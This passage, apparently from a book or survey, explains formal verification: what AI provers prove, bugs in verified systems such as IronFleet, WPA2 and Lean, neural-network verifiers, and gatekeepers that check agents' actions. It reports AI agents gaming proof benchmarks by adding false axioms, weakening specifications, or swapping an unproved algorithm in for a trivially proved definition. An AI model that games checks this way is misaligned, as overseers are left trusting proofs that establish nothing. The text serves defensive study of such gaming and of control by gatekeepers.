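Ma and colleagues argue that the formal version is still better, because about 94 percent of those fixes also passed verification, while only 80 percent of the fixes based on structured English passed an audit. The difference between these percentages is hard to interpret because the verifier checked each fix against the specification, while the auditors looked for any input on which the fix behaved differently from the original programmers' solution.

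The audit shows how much ordinary tests miss. Of the model's unaided fixes, 85.0 percent passed the hidden tests, but only 58.2 percent also worked on every input the auditors tried.

### Valid proofs that establish nothing useful

A proof can pass every check and still establish almost nothing about the program if the specification is too weak. One of the bugs in *SWE-Proof* cut off part of a plot because the software computed the plot's edges from too few points. The specification for the fix requires a box that contains every point and has at least one point on each side. Without the second requirement, a program that returned a box ten times too large would have passed.

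Contradictory assumptions are worse, because they let every program meet the specification. For example, no input can satisfy a precondition that requires a list to be empty and also to have a first item. A false axiom about a library function can have the same effect on everything that relies on it. Bursuc and colleagues had to guard against models adding false assumptions in Dafny or Verus, using Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, or trying to replace a requirement with "true".

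Some methods are subtler. Ye and colleagues describe a submission for a library that finds shortest paths. The agent defined the required function as "the smallest cost that any path has", which is the specification's own description of the right answer. This definition made the proofs trivial, but a computer cannot run it. The agent then used a Lean feature to attach an ordinary path-finding algorithm that would run in its place. The algorithm gave correct results on 20,440 test graphs, but nobody had proved anything about it. Adding requirements to the specification would not have helped, because the definition would have satisfied them too.

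Benchmark designers now use several defences against such proofs:

- The *Vero* grader copies only the parts that an agent may edit into a fresh project, so changes to the specification disappear. It also rejects the feature that separates the proved function from the running one.
- It lists the axioms behind each theorem and accepts only Lean's three standard ones unless a human curator has approved another. This led it to reject 368 results, mostly because the agent had let compiled code perform a calculation instead of the kernel. Many of those results may be true, but accepting them means trusting Lean's compiler, and *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports that bugs in it have produced proofs of contradictions.
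- Ma and colleagues require the verifier to reject the original faulty code. They also change the correct code one operator at a time and expect it to reject the altered versions, since a specification that accepts them is probably too weak.
- Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that no program can meet a specification. Such proofs exposed several mistakes that the human reviewers had missed.

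These defences work better against cheating than against misunderstanding. After inspecting a sample of successful results, Bursuc and colleagues estimated that about 9 percent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 percent were poor translations. The models had solved those tasks without cheating, but the tasks were not the intended ones. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalise part of statistics, reports three badly stated theorems that survived several rounds of review by an AI before a person found the errors by constructing counterexamples.

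### What better provers can and cannot change

Better provers make proofs cheaper. GPT-5.5's attempts to write and prove all 43 *Vero* projects cost $2,865, or about $106 for each one it completed. These projects are much smaller and simpler than seL4, so their costs are not comparable, but at that price developers could verify many components they now only test. It is less clear whether agents can keep proofs up to date as software changes, and Ye and colleagues leave that question to future work.

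When searching for proofs takes less effort, people will also prove more true statements. A better prover might settle Antihydra, for example, though its failure would not show that no proof exists.

The theory and the checker determine which programs have acceptable proofs, whatever prover we use. A language model can only find those proofs sooner than an exhaustive search would. The model is itself a program, and its random choices don't exempt it from the theorems, because another program could try every possible choice in turn. By Rice's corollary, any sound combination of prover and checker must therefore miss some programs that never send the secret key.

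A model could propose a new axiom and use it to prove more theorems. The checker can confirm what follows from the axiom but cannot determine whether it is true. People have to decide that before adding it to the axioms the checker accepts.

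## What a correctness proof leaves out

A correctness proof shows that a model meets a specification. The model is a mathematical description of the program and of whatever it runs on. Better provers let people prove more programs correct, but the proofs still apply only to the model. For example, the first proof of the binary search FIND was valid for a model with ordinary addition, so it missed the overflow in 32-bit arithmetic.

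A correctness proof shows that if the program's surroundings behave as the model describes, every run of the program meets the specification. People write the model and the specification, and a proof checker cannot compare either with the world. The trusted base is everything that must be right for the theorem to be true of the running system. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues say it includes the specification, the verification tools, and the libraries, operating system and hardware that the program uses.

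Errors in the trusted base have nothing to do with undecidability. Suppose we had an oracle that always determined correctly whether a modelled program meets its specification, which no algorithm can do. If FIND were modelled with ordinary addition, the oracle would correctly answer "yes", but the real program could still overflow.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca and colleagues examined three systems that had machine-checked proofs. Each keeps copies of data on several servers, so that the service survives when one crashes. IronFleet uses a version of Paxos, and Verdi uses a similar protocol called Raft. Chapar is a data store with a weaker guarantee, that nobody sees an effect before its cause.

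The team read the code and the specifications, and checked whether bugs known from one system occurred in the others. They also ran the servers while a test tool duplicated and reordered network packets and made disk operations fail. They spent more than eight months on this and looked specifically for mistakes in the protocols.

| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, the unverified code between the verified part and the network or disk | 11 | A server loses data if it crashes while saving a snapshot |
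| Specification | 2 | A test compares the wrong variable and so always succeeds |
| Verification tools | 3 | The build tool accepts every program after the solver crashes |
| Protocols | 0 | |

In most of the shim-layer bugs, the verified code relied on something its surroundings did not provide. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its shim layer sent updates by UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets. When a packet arrived twice, the server could overwrite a newer value with an older one.

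Another bug crashed a function that the Verdi team had verified. The function calls itself once for each log entry that another server is missing, and it ran out of stack memory when that server was more than 500,000 requests behind. In Coq, the function halts on every input and returns the right list, because the model sets no limit on memory. Holzmann's ban on recursion in spacecraft code prevents this kind of failure.

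Two of the tool bugs made each other worse. IronFleet's build tool read the verifier's output only as far as the line that gives the number of errors. If the solver crashed, the verifier printed zero on that line and a warning about the crash after it, so the build tool missed the warning and accepted any program, including one that asserted "false". The solver shipped with IronFleet did crash, because it was packaged with incompatible libraries.

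Fonseca and colleagues also sampled a year of bug reports for four widely used systems without proofs, and found 12 protocol bugs among 555. They warn against comparing the totals, since the systems without proofs are much larger and have many more users than the three research prototypes. Comparing parts within the prototypes is more informative. All 16 bugs were in the specifications, shim layers and auxiliary tools, which typically had only a few hundred lines each, while a long search of the complicated protocols found none.

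They attribute this to redundancy. One programming mistake is enough to break unverified code, but verified code violates its intended property only if the specification or the verifier also has a matching mistake that hides the programmer's.

### A specification that asked for too little

The other specification bug was in IronFleet. When a server's reply gets lost, the client sends its request again, and the server has to recognise the repeat. Otherwise a bank using the system might make the same payment twice. IronFleet's servers did recognise repeats, but its specification did not require them to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification.

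The developers confirmed the gap but did not consider it a bug. They had promised linearizability, which roughly means that the servers together behave like a single machine, and they did not think this included handling each request exactly once. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. Whichever definition is better, a programmer who knew only that IronFleet was verified could easily have relied on a guarantee that nobody had proved.

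### The WPA2 handshake

WPA2 is a security protocol for Wi-Fi. A device and a router that share a password exchange four messages, called a handshake, to agree on a new encryption key. The encryption method then numbers the messages it protects and must never use the same number twice with the same key.

*A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) proved the Wi-Fi handshake correct, and other researchers had proved the encryption method secure. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens disclosed that an attacker within radio range could make a device reinstall a key it was already using. This restarted the message numbering, and the attacker could then decrypt messages. The weakness was in the standard itself, so even a device that followed it exactly could be vulnerable.

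Galois' *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*, by a company that specialises in such proofs, points out that the disclosure did not invalidate the earlier theorems, because they never covered the behaviour involved. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11’s WPA2*, identify three simplifications in the 2005 model:

- It treated each handshake as a fixed sequence of messages, although the standard allows a router to repeat a message that seems to have been lost.
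- It included a counter for the key that all devices on the network share, but left out the other counters.
- It did not describe the properties of the encryption that uses the keys, including what happens when a number recurs.

Any one of these was enough to hide the problem. The two older proofs also covered the handshake and the encryption method separately, and nobody had proved that the combination was secure. The encryption method is secure only if the numbers never repeat, and the handshake proof did not establish this.

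Cremers and colleagues built a model that includes the repeated messages, the counters and a power-saving mode, and that lets the attacker learn a key whenever a number recurs. They analysed it with Tamarin, an automatic prover for security protocols. Without patches, the model reproduces the attacks. With two patches added to the model, Tamarin proved that the keys stay secret and that each side has completed the handshake with the partner it expects. The first patch stops a device from resetting the numbering of a key already in use, and the second makes it delete the shared group key before it enters the power-saving mode.

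Tamarin's computation took about two hours, with some manual guidance for three of roughly 70 lemmas, although undecidability means the tool can run forever on some protocols. The whole project took about twelve person-months, and the team spent much of that time working out the requirements of a standard more than three thousand pages long.

The new theorem has limits too. Cremers and colleagues left open whether an attacker can still make a device reinstall a group key, and their model excludes the software and chips that implement the standard. Some Wi-Fi chips, for example, kept encrypting and sending messages after a device had disconnected, a flaw known as Kr00k.

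### Memory that changes by itself and secrets that leak through time

Proofs about software usually model a processor by its instruction set, which defines what each instruction does to the registers and memory. In this model, memory changes only when an instruction or a device writes to it. The model therefore omits Rowhammer, an effect researchers reported in 2014, in which repeatedly accessing one row of memory cells can flip bits in neighbouring rows.

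Spectre, an attack disclosed in January 2018, exploits processors that save time by predicting which instructions will come next and running them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces of the work remain in its caches. Those traces change how long later operations take, and another program can infer secret data by measuring those times. The instruction set does not specify how long anything takes, so a proof based on it cannot exclude such a leak.

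The confidentiality proof for the seL4 microkernel covers every way of passing information through the kernel's stored data but does not cover timing, according to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. Slides from NICTA (2013), the Australian research institute where the proof originated, list two more restrictions: devices must not write directly to memory, and the kernel must not deliver their interrupts to programs.

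Members of the seL4 team have since worked on what they call time protection. Before the kernel switches from one partition to another, it clears the parts of the processor that the first partition could have influenced, such as small caches and the records used to guess which instructions come next. Large caches take too long to clear, so each partition gets its own share of them. The time needed for clearing can depend on what the first partition did, so the kernel waits until a fixed moment before it starts the second.

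A proof of time protection has to show that the second partition's timing depends only on things the first cannot influence, but it doesn't need to predict how many nanoseconds each operation takes. The proof requires the hardware to provide a way to clear or divide everything that affects timing, and many processors don't. On the x86 and Arm systems the team evaluated, many parts of the processor had no instruction to clear them, and some of these could not be switched off either, so certain leaks were impossible to close. Software could do the waiting fairly well. The team is now adding the requirements for time protection to seL4's existing proofs.

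### Bugs reported in 2026

Ten AI agents recently wrote and verified lean-zip, a compression library in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how an engineer removed the theorems and documentation and set another AI agent to attack the code. The paper reports no memory errors in the library's compiled Lean code in nearly 106 million test runs over about 19 hours.

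The agent did find two bugs outside the proofs. The part of lean-zip that opens archives had no theorems, and it used the size stated in a file without comparing it with the file's real size. A false size could make the program run out of memory and crash. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses. When a program requested an enormous block of memory, the runtime added a few bytes for its own records, and the sum wrapped round to a small number, much as low + high did in FIND. The runtime then allocated far too little space. According to Lean's release notes (2026), version 4.29.1 fixed this bug on 14 April.

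The theorem about lean-zip is also weaker than it may seem. A library that always returned its input unchanged would satisfy it. The theorem covers only data that lean-zip compressed itself, not damaged or malicious files.

Some of the bugs were in how Lean checks proofs. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) presents a proof of 0 = 1 that the kernel accepted. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) exploits a bug in stable Lean versions up to 4.33.1 to get a bogus proof of the theorem marked as checked.

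*The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) describes nine years of experience with HACL*, a cryptographic library that Firefox and Linux use. Its developers wrote 245,000 lines of verified code, from which a compiler generates 135,000 lines of C and assembly. They twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in about 1,800 lines of unverified C that adapt the library to different computers.

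*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux, a newer library, and in a related library. Nine were in unverified code, and one of these caused real decryption failures in a protocol that the messaging service Signal uses. Bhargavan, whose company Cryspen makes libcrux, wrote in February that nobody had yet found a bug in its verified code, but the current version of Kobeissi's preprint, revised in June, places four of the thirteen in verified specifications and proofs. These include a wrong constant and a false proof about how the library stores data.

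Kobeissi and Cryspen are on bad terms, so independent confirmation of those four would be valuable. But Bhargavan and Kobeissi agree that most of the bugs come from unverified code and that specifications can be wrong. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in AWS's verified cryptographic library, though he reports that the two projects differ greatly in how well they document what their proofs cover.

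### Properties that refer to people or other machines

Some properties are easy to specify because they concern only the program. "Never writes outside an array" refers to addresses and array sizes, which the model already contains, and the same definition works for every program. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) describes a project that proves, one function at a time, that code is free of certain kinds of undefined behaviour, such as invalid memory accesses. The project has found no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerabilities, which suggests that the existing tests were good. It did find incorrect safety comments and functions missing the required "unsafe" label, because writing a formal specification forced people to state exactly what each function needs from its caller.

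Properties that involve other machines are harder. Engineers can model the other machines, as Cremers and colleagues modelled routers and attackers, but the theorem then covers only what the modelled machines can do. IronFleet's clients can send the same request twice, and someone had to decide whether to include duplicate requests in the specification.

Properties that refer to people are the hardest to specify. Suppose a hospital wants a program that shows a patient's record only to that patient's doctors. The program receives messages and has no way to identify who is at the keyboard. An engineer might therefore specify that it sends the record only in reply to a request from a logged-in account on the patient's list of doctors. The engineer can prove that property, but not that the list is correct or that no doctor has walked away from an open session, because those facts about the hospital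 are not in the model.

Such mistakes are especially likely to survive verification. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) warns that if designers trust the wrong component and write that trust into the specification, a prover will prove the wrong design correct. Writing the specification does at least force designers to state early whom and what they trust. Researchers disagree about whether anyone could write an adequate specification for harm caused by an AI system.

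### Checking the specification

An engineer can test a specification by proving theorems about it before proving anything about the program. For example, a sorting program's specification might say only that "the output is in ascending order". The engineer would expect each input to have only one correct output, but an attempt to prove this fails because the empty list is in ascending order and so satisfies the specification for every input. The engineer then adds that the output must contain the same items as the input.

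Fonseca and colleagues similarly combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter and proved that a single request to add one could take the counter to any value. This confirmed that the specification allowed servers to execute the same request more than once. They recommend that someone other than the specification's author write such theorems, because the author is likely to overlook the same case twice.

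Like Ma and colleagues, Fonseca's team checked the specification against deliberately damaged programs, using a tool that disables random parts of the code. For three IronFleet functions, the tool needed on average 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to find a change that switched off the recognition of repeats and still passed verification. This method can expose a missing requirement without anyone having to guess what it is, but a person has to decide whether the lost behaviour mattered. The team also tested the verifier on programs it should reject. Their full set of tests, which includes the faulty network and disk, detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

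These methods find discrepancies between things that people have written down or built into the code. If everyone forgot the same requirement, the theorems and the damaged programs may not reveal the omission.

### Shortening the list of assumptions

Proofs can also cover the compiled binary. Where seL4 has such a proof, users no longer need to trust the compiler or linker. The remaining risk inside the kernel is in hand-written assembly, start-up code and the code that manages caches and address translation, which people review by hand. The cache-clearing bug that crashed verified configurations of seL4 was in this code. seL4's developers argue on the project's website that they left this code unverified because of limited resources and that the method could cover it, since they know of other groups that have verified similar low-level code.

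The next step is to verify the hardware. A proof that a processor's circuits carry out its instruction set correctly would expose many design errors, but it would not exclude Spectre, because a processor can execute every instruction correctly and still leak information through timing. Excluding such leaks requires a description of the processor that specifies which stored state can affect timing and how software can clear it. Rowhammer is a physical disturbance between memory cells, so the designer also has to assume that the chips keep their contents, which engineers can test only by measurement.

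Some assumptions will therefore remain in any system, but developers can at least list them. The seL4 website lists five: assembly code, boot code, the machine interface, hardware, and devices' direct access to memory. Testers can use such a list to decide where to concentrate, and buyers can use it to check whether the assumptions are true of a particular product. Galois criticises researchers who claim to have "proved this protocol secure" to avoid making a narrower claim that would sound less interesting. Readers who take the broad claim literally have no reason to examine what the proof left out.

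The list and the specification must also stay accurate as the software changes. If a proof fails shortly before a release, the developers can repair the code or weaken the specification until the proof succeeds, and weakening the specification is often quicker. *After Cheap Discovery* therefore recommends reviewing every change to a specification as carefully as a change to the code.

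## Neural networks and agents as objects of verification

A trained neural network always halts, and proving this doesn't require a ranking function, but other questions about its behaviour can still be very hard to answer.

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. A popular function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with 0. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. One run from inputs to outputs, called a forward pass, takes a fixed amount of arithmetic. Each network in ACAS Xu, an experimental set that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, has 300 ReLU units and about 13,000 weights, so a pass takes roughly 13,000 multiplications.

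The programmers of seL4 could write down an invariant for each data structure because they had designed it. Nobody designs a neural network's individual weights, so a verifier has to work from the arithmetic alone.

### A two-unit network

Here is a very small network with one input:

```
program CLIP(x):
    a = max(0, x)
    b = max(0, x − 1)
    return a − b
```

Suppose x lies between −2 and 2, and the specification is that the output never exceeds 1.2. Abstract interpretation with ranges puts a between 0 and 2 and b between 0 and 1, so a − b lies between −1 and 2, which doesn't prove the specification. As with SUM2, the separate ranges lose the connection between two quantities that change together.

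Splitting each unit into two cases gives an exact answer. If a unit's input is zero or less, the unit is off and outputs 0. Otherwise, it is on and outputs its input unchanged.

| a | b | Possible inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | −2 to 0 | 0 |
| On | Off | 0 to 1 | x, so at most 1 |
| On | On | 1 to 2 | x − (x − 1) = 1 |
| Off | On | None | |

The output never exceeds 1, so the specification is true. Within each case only linear formulas remain, and linear programming finds their largest value even when a network has thousands of inputs. A network with n ReLU units has at most 2ⁿ cases, so a verifier that goes through all of them is sound, complete and certain to terminate. Questions about all inputs are undecidable for LOOP programs, but a ReLU network is too simple to simulate a Turing machine for an arbitrary number of steps. (Transformers, the networks behind language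 models, also use exponentials. For formulas with exponentials of real numbers, logicians have proved decidability only on the assumption of an unproved conjecture in number theory.)

An ACAS Xu network has 300 units, so 2ⁿ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and a practical verifier has to avoid checking most of the cases. Often a unit stays on or stays off for every input being checked. If x lies between 0.5 and 0.7, for example, a is on and b is off, and ranges alone show that the output is between 0.5 and 0.7.

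A verifier can also bound each unit by a straight line instead of a range. For x between −2 and 2, a is never above (x + 2)/2, and b is never below (x − 1)/2. Subtracting the second line from the first gives an upper limit of 1.5 for the output, which is better than 2 but still not good enough. The verifier then splits a into two cases, off and on. If a is off, so is b, and the output is 0. If a is on, the output is x − b, and since b is never below x − 1, the output is at most 1. The verifier doesn't need to split b. This method is called branch and bound. α,β-CROWN, a leading tool from a team based at the University of Illinois, combines it with an automatic search for the best lines.

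### Why no fast method is known

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given property is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, but finding one is as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

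Writing a logic puzzle as a network shows why verification is difficult. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "p or not q or r", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. With true as 1 and false as 0, the unit max(0, 1 − p − (1 − q) − r) outputs 1 if this clause is false and 0 if it is true. The network outputs 1 minus the sum of these units, so its output is 1 only if every clause is true. Two more units for each variable compute p − max(0, 2p − 1), which is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so a second output can detect inputs that are neither true nor false. A fast verifier for all such networks would quickly solve all such puzzles, which are a standard NP-complete problem.

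NP-completeness concerns the worst case. Katz and colleagues' verification tool, also named Reluplex, extends the simplex algorithm for linear programming. It temporarily allows a unit's input and output to be inconsistent, repairs the inconsistencies as it runs, and splits a unit only when repairs fail. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which extends this approach to image networks, observes that in many cases no split is necessary.

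Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 100 puzzles like the one above, each with a known answer and up to 100 variables, to test verifiers in VNN-COMP, an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four tools answered all 100 correctly.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

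Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted eight teams. In 2026 there were 13 tools, and α,β-CROWN won. These are some of its results:

| Networks | Weights in each | Property | Time limit per question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice meets set conditions for given ranges of distance, angle and speed | 116 seconds | 139 proved and 47 refuted, out of 186 |
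| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | The class stays the same throughout a box around a sentence's paraphrases | 20 seconds | 418 proved and 662 refuted, out of 1,080 |
| Small vision transformers | About 70,000 | The class survives tiny changes to an image | 100 seconds | 123 proved, out of 200 |
| Traffic-sign networks | 0.9 to 1.8 million | The same | 480 seconds | None proved and 36 refuted, out of 45 |
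| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | The same | 100 seconds | 139 proved and 38 refuted, out of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | The class survives changes to one or more pixels | 20 minutes on average | 18 proved, out of 18 |

The ACAS Xu verification problems took between seconds and days to solve when researchers first studied them, and some runs never finished. α,β-CROWN now solves many of them in about two seconds.

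The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network in the table has about 2,000 times as many weights as the transformers, yet the winner answered every question about it. Some of those questions allow only a single pixel to change, so most units probably can't switch. These percentages don't describe typical images, because the organisers of several image tests removed the questions that a simple method could answer.

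Verifiers also have bugs. Ladner and colleagues penalised NeuralSAT 94 times and nnenum 58 times for wrong answers or missing counterexamples, and even penalised the winner once. False claims of proof are especially hard to notice. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, while the next best tool reported 123. Nobody has refuted any of ACT's claims, but the test mostly excludes images for which an attack could find a counterexample, so it would reveal few mistakes. In the long term, the organisers aim to require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check. This would matter even more for tools like Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code, and which came second without a penalty.

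Language models are much harder to verify. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains that tools for large networks usually give up completeness. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million weights. They certified that statements such as "this part of the network gives most weight to this word" hold for all small changes to the numbers that represent the text. But by their estimate, these changes were only 3 to 7 percent of the size needed to turn one word fragment into its nearest neighbour, so the certificates don't cover replacing even one word. The bounds for the whole network are also weaker than a proof, because they rest on an estimate from sampled points, which Zhang and colleagues doubled for safety. They found no counterexamples.

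### Training a network to be verifiable

Programmers rewrite code so that an analyser accepts it, and developers can train a network for the same reason. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes theorems that make this look promising. They show that networks that can be verified using plain ranges of values can approximate the same functions as ordinary networks. However, the construction in the proof probably needs exponentially many units.

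Certified training is a practical way to make neural networks easier to verify. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors on example images. Certified training also computes ranges that contain every value each layer could produce under small changes to an image, and adjusts the weights to reduce the worst error those ranges allow. This keeps the ranges narrow from layer to layer.

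Making a network easier to verify reduces its accuracy. The table shows CIFAR-10 networks from the competition's most demanding test of certified training. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each colour value runs from 0 to 255. An image is "certified" if the network classifies it correctly and α,β-CROWN proved that no permitted change alters the class.

| Network | Permitted change | Correct | Certified | Verifier ran out of time |
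|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wide | 2 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard width | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Wide | 8 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

Ordinary training reaches about 95 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, though often with larger networks, so the gap is not entirely due to verifiability. With a permitted change of 8, the verifiable networks misclassify more than two-fifths of the unaltered photographs.

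Some of the loss in certified images comes from the verifier's limit of 1,000 seconds per image. An image may still be safe if the verifier ran out of time on it. For a permitted change of 2, the true share of safe images is therefore between 66.0 and 72.6 percent for the standard network, and between 60.3 and 74.6 percent for the wide one. The wide network may be the more robust of the two, even though fewer of its images were certified.

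### Proofs about real numbers

Most verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, but a computer rounds after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In single precision, for example, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, because the first sum has no exact representation and the computer rounds it down. Subtracting first gives 1. Graphics processors split sums among many parallel units, so the order can differ between runs.

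Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that an attacker can exploit this. A unit in the network can compute a sum like the one above to detect where the network is running, and later layers can use the result to change the answer. A proof that the network behaves well in real-number arithmetic is then correct, but the deployed network misclassifies its inputs. The attack worked against every verifier they tested.

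In networks that nobody has tampered with, rounding usually changes the outputs only slightly, so it mainly threatens proofs that succeed by a tiny margin. VNN-COMP's scoring allows for such cases. If a counterexample violates the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed in the outputs, the tool that found it gets full points and a tool that claimed a proof loses none, so opposite answers can both score.

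More precise arithmetic in the verifier would not close the gap, because the verifier would still analyse a different function from the one that runs. The developer can instead change the deployed network. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors have a known limit that a proof can account for.

### Why robustness is provable and harmlessness is not

Most of the properties in the competition are versions of local robustness. A network that puts an image x in class c is robust at x, for a permitted change ε, if it scores c at least as high as any other class on every image whose colour values each differ from those of x by at most ε. This condition involves only the network's numerical inputs and outputs, so a verifier can work with it directly.

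Local robustness requires only that a network give the same answer for a picture that a person has already labelled and for very similar pictures. This avoids having to define what the picture shows. Galois asks how anyone could define the relation between pixel values that makes a picture a stop sign and not a tree. Nobody has such a definition, which is why people train a network instead. If the network gets the original picture wrong, a robustness proof shows that it gives the same wrong answer for the similar ones.

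Engineers also have to be able to describe the set of similar pictures. In one competition test, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Proofs for every photograph in a test set would still not cover a sign that a driver sees from a new angle.

Engineers can write richer specifications when the inputs have physical meaning. The inputs of ACAS Xu are distances, angles and speeds, so a specification can describe a situation, such as a slow aircraft far away, and limit the advice the network may give in it. For a network that estimates the remaining life of an aircraft part, the competition includes a specification that the estimate must change in the right direction as the sensor readings shift.

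"Gives no harmful answer" cannot be defined from the network and its input and output texts alone, because whether an answer does harm depends on who reads it, what they already know and what they do next. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out that a formal version would need definitions of harm and causation, as well as a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. They cite theoretical proposals for defining harm and causation but concede that neither is easy to formalise in general.

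One could formally define a harmful answer as any answer that a second network scores above 0.5, but a proof would show only that the second network scores the first network's answers at 0.5 or below. The proofs for the sentence classifiers in the table have a similar limitation. The data come from questions to medical chatbots and from people asking whether they are talking to a robot, but the proofs cover only a classifier with 4,000 weights. They do not cover the much larger language model that turns each sentence into the classifier's input numbers. The boxes may also leave out a paraphrase that nobody generated.

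### From a network to an agent

A language model produces text by repeating forward passes, each of which helps to choose the next word or part of a word. An agent adds a second loop, in which the text can be an instruction to do something:

```
program AGENT(task):
    history = task
    repeat up to 100 times:
        action = NETWORK(history)
        if action = "finish": stop
        result = PERFORM(action)
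        add result to history
```

If PERFORM can only look up entries in a fixed table, AGENT halts after at most 100 actions. It is then equivalent to one very deep network, and questions about it are decidable in principle, though present verifiers are far from able to decide them.

Suppose PERFORM also runs programs that the network writes, and the network copies out any program it finds in the task. If the task contains W, the program that leaks the secret key if and only if P halts on x, then AGENT leaks the key exactly when W does. So no verifier that always stops can correctly tell, for every task, whether AGENT leaks the key. Knowing all the network's weights would not help, because the difficulty is in the program that arrives with the task.

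An agent without a step limit can simulate a Turing machine even if it can't run programs. If it can read and write a file of unlimited size, the file can serve as the tape, and the network only has to follow the machine's finite table of rules.

A time limit on every action makes AGENT halt again, but it doesn't show what the agent does before the limit. The limit also may not cover everything the agent starts, because an action that takes a second can schedule another program to run the following night.

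### Gatekeepers

The main response to these difficulties is to leave the network unverified and instead verify a gatekeeper, a simple component that checks each proposed action and blocks those it cannot approve. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture, a version of this approach for control software. It combines a complex, unverified controller that performs well, a simple, verified controller, and a switch that hands control to the simple one before the complex one can cause an accident.

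Suppose a neural network drives a vehicle towards a wall. The vehicle is d metres away and moving at v metres a second. Its brakes can slow it by 8 metres a second every second, so it needs v²/16 metres to stop. Twice a second, the network proposes an acceleration, and the gatekeeper calculates where the vehicle would be half a second later. It approves the proposal only if the vehicle could still stop in time from there. Otherwise it applies the brakes.

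At 20 metres per second and 40 metres from the wall, the network proposes to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. Half a second later the vehicle would be moving at 21 metres per second, 29.75 metres from the wall, and would need about 27.6 metres to stop, so the gatekeeper allows it. The network then proposes the same acceleration, which would leave the vehicle 19 metres from the wall and needing 30.25 metres to stop. The gatekeeper brakes instead, and the vehicle stops about two metres short of the wall.

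The proof uses the invariant that d, the distance to the wall, is at least v²/16, the distance needed to stop. The gatekeeper approves only actions that preserve this invariant, and braking preserves it because both distances shrink by the same amount. Since the proof does not depend on the network, it covers every network, including one that an attacker has trained to hit the wall, just as seL4's proof covers every program that runs in a partition.

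In shielding, an algorithm computes the gatekeeper's rule. Roderick Bloem and colleagues introduced the idea in 2015, and researchers soon applied it to systems that learn by trial and error. For example, a robot might move along a corridor with a charger at one end. Each step, including standing still, uses one unit of charge, and the robot must never run out of charge anywhere but at the charger. The algorithm starts with all combinations of position and charge except the forbidden ones. It deletes every combination from which no action is certain to lead to a remaining combination, and repeats this until nothing changes. The first round deletes the case where the robot is two cells from the charger with one unit left, and the second deletes the case where it is three cells away with two units. The remaining combinations are those in which the charge is at least the distance to the charger.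 The shield blocks any action that could leave this set. The robot always has a permitted action, because the algorithm has deleted every combination without one.

This calculation works on finite models and can suffer from state explosion. For continuous systems, researchers sometimes train a small network to describe the safe set, then verify that network together with a model of the system. VNN-COMP 2026 included 12 such problems, about systems with two to six variables. The best tools proved six of the safety claims and refuted the other six, so training alone had not made these descriptions reliable.

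### What the model and the fallback must satisfy

A gatekeeper's proof applies to a real system only if the model includes everything the system might do. On a wet road, the brakes might slow the vehicle by only 4 metres per second each second. Stopping from 21 metres per second would then take about 55 metres, and the gatekeeper would have approved an action that led to a crash. The designer has to assume the weakest possible braking, the largest error in the measured distance and the longest delay before the brakes respond. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly require a world model to cover all future effects relevant to the safety specification and, where possible, to include too much rather than too little. A more cautious model makes the gatekeeper block more harmless actions, so engineers again give up some completeness to keep soundness.

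The proof depends on the measurements as much as on the physics. If a second neural network estimates the distance from camera images, the proof holds only if that network is right, and recognising a wall raises the same problem as defining a stop sign. A radar with a known maximum error avoids this problem, at least for walls.

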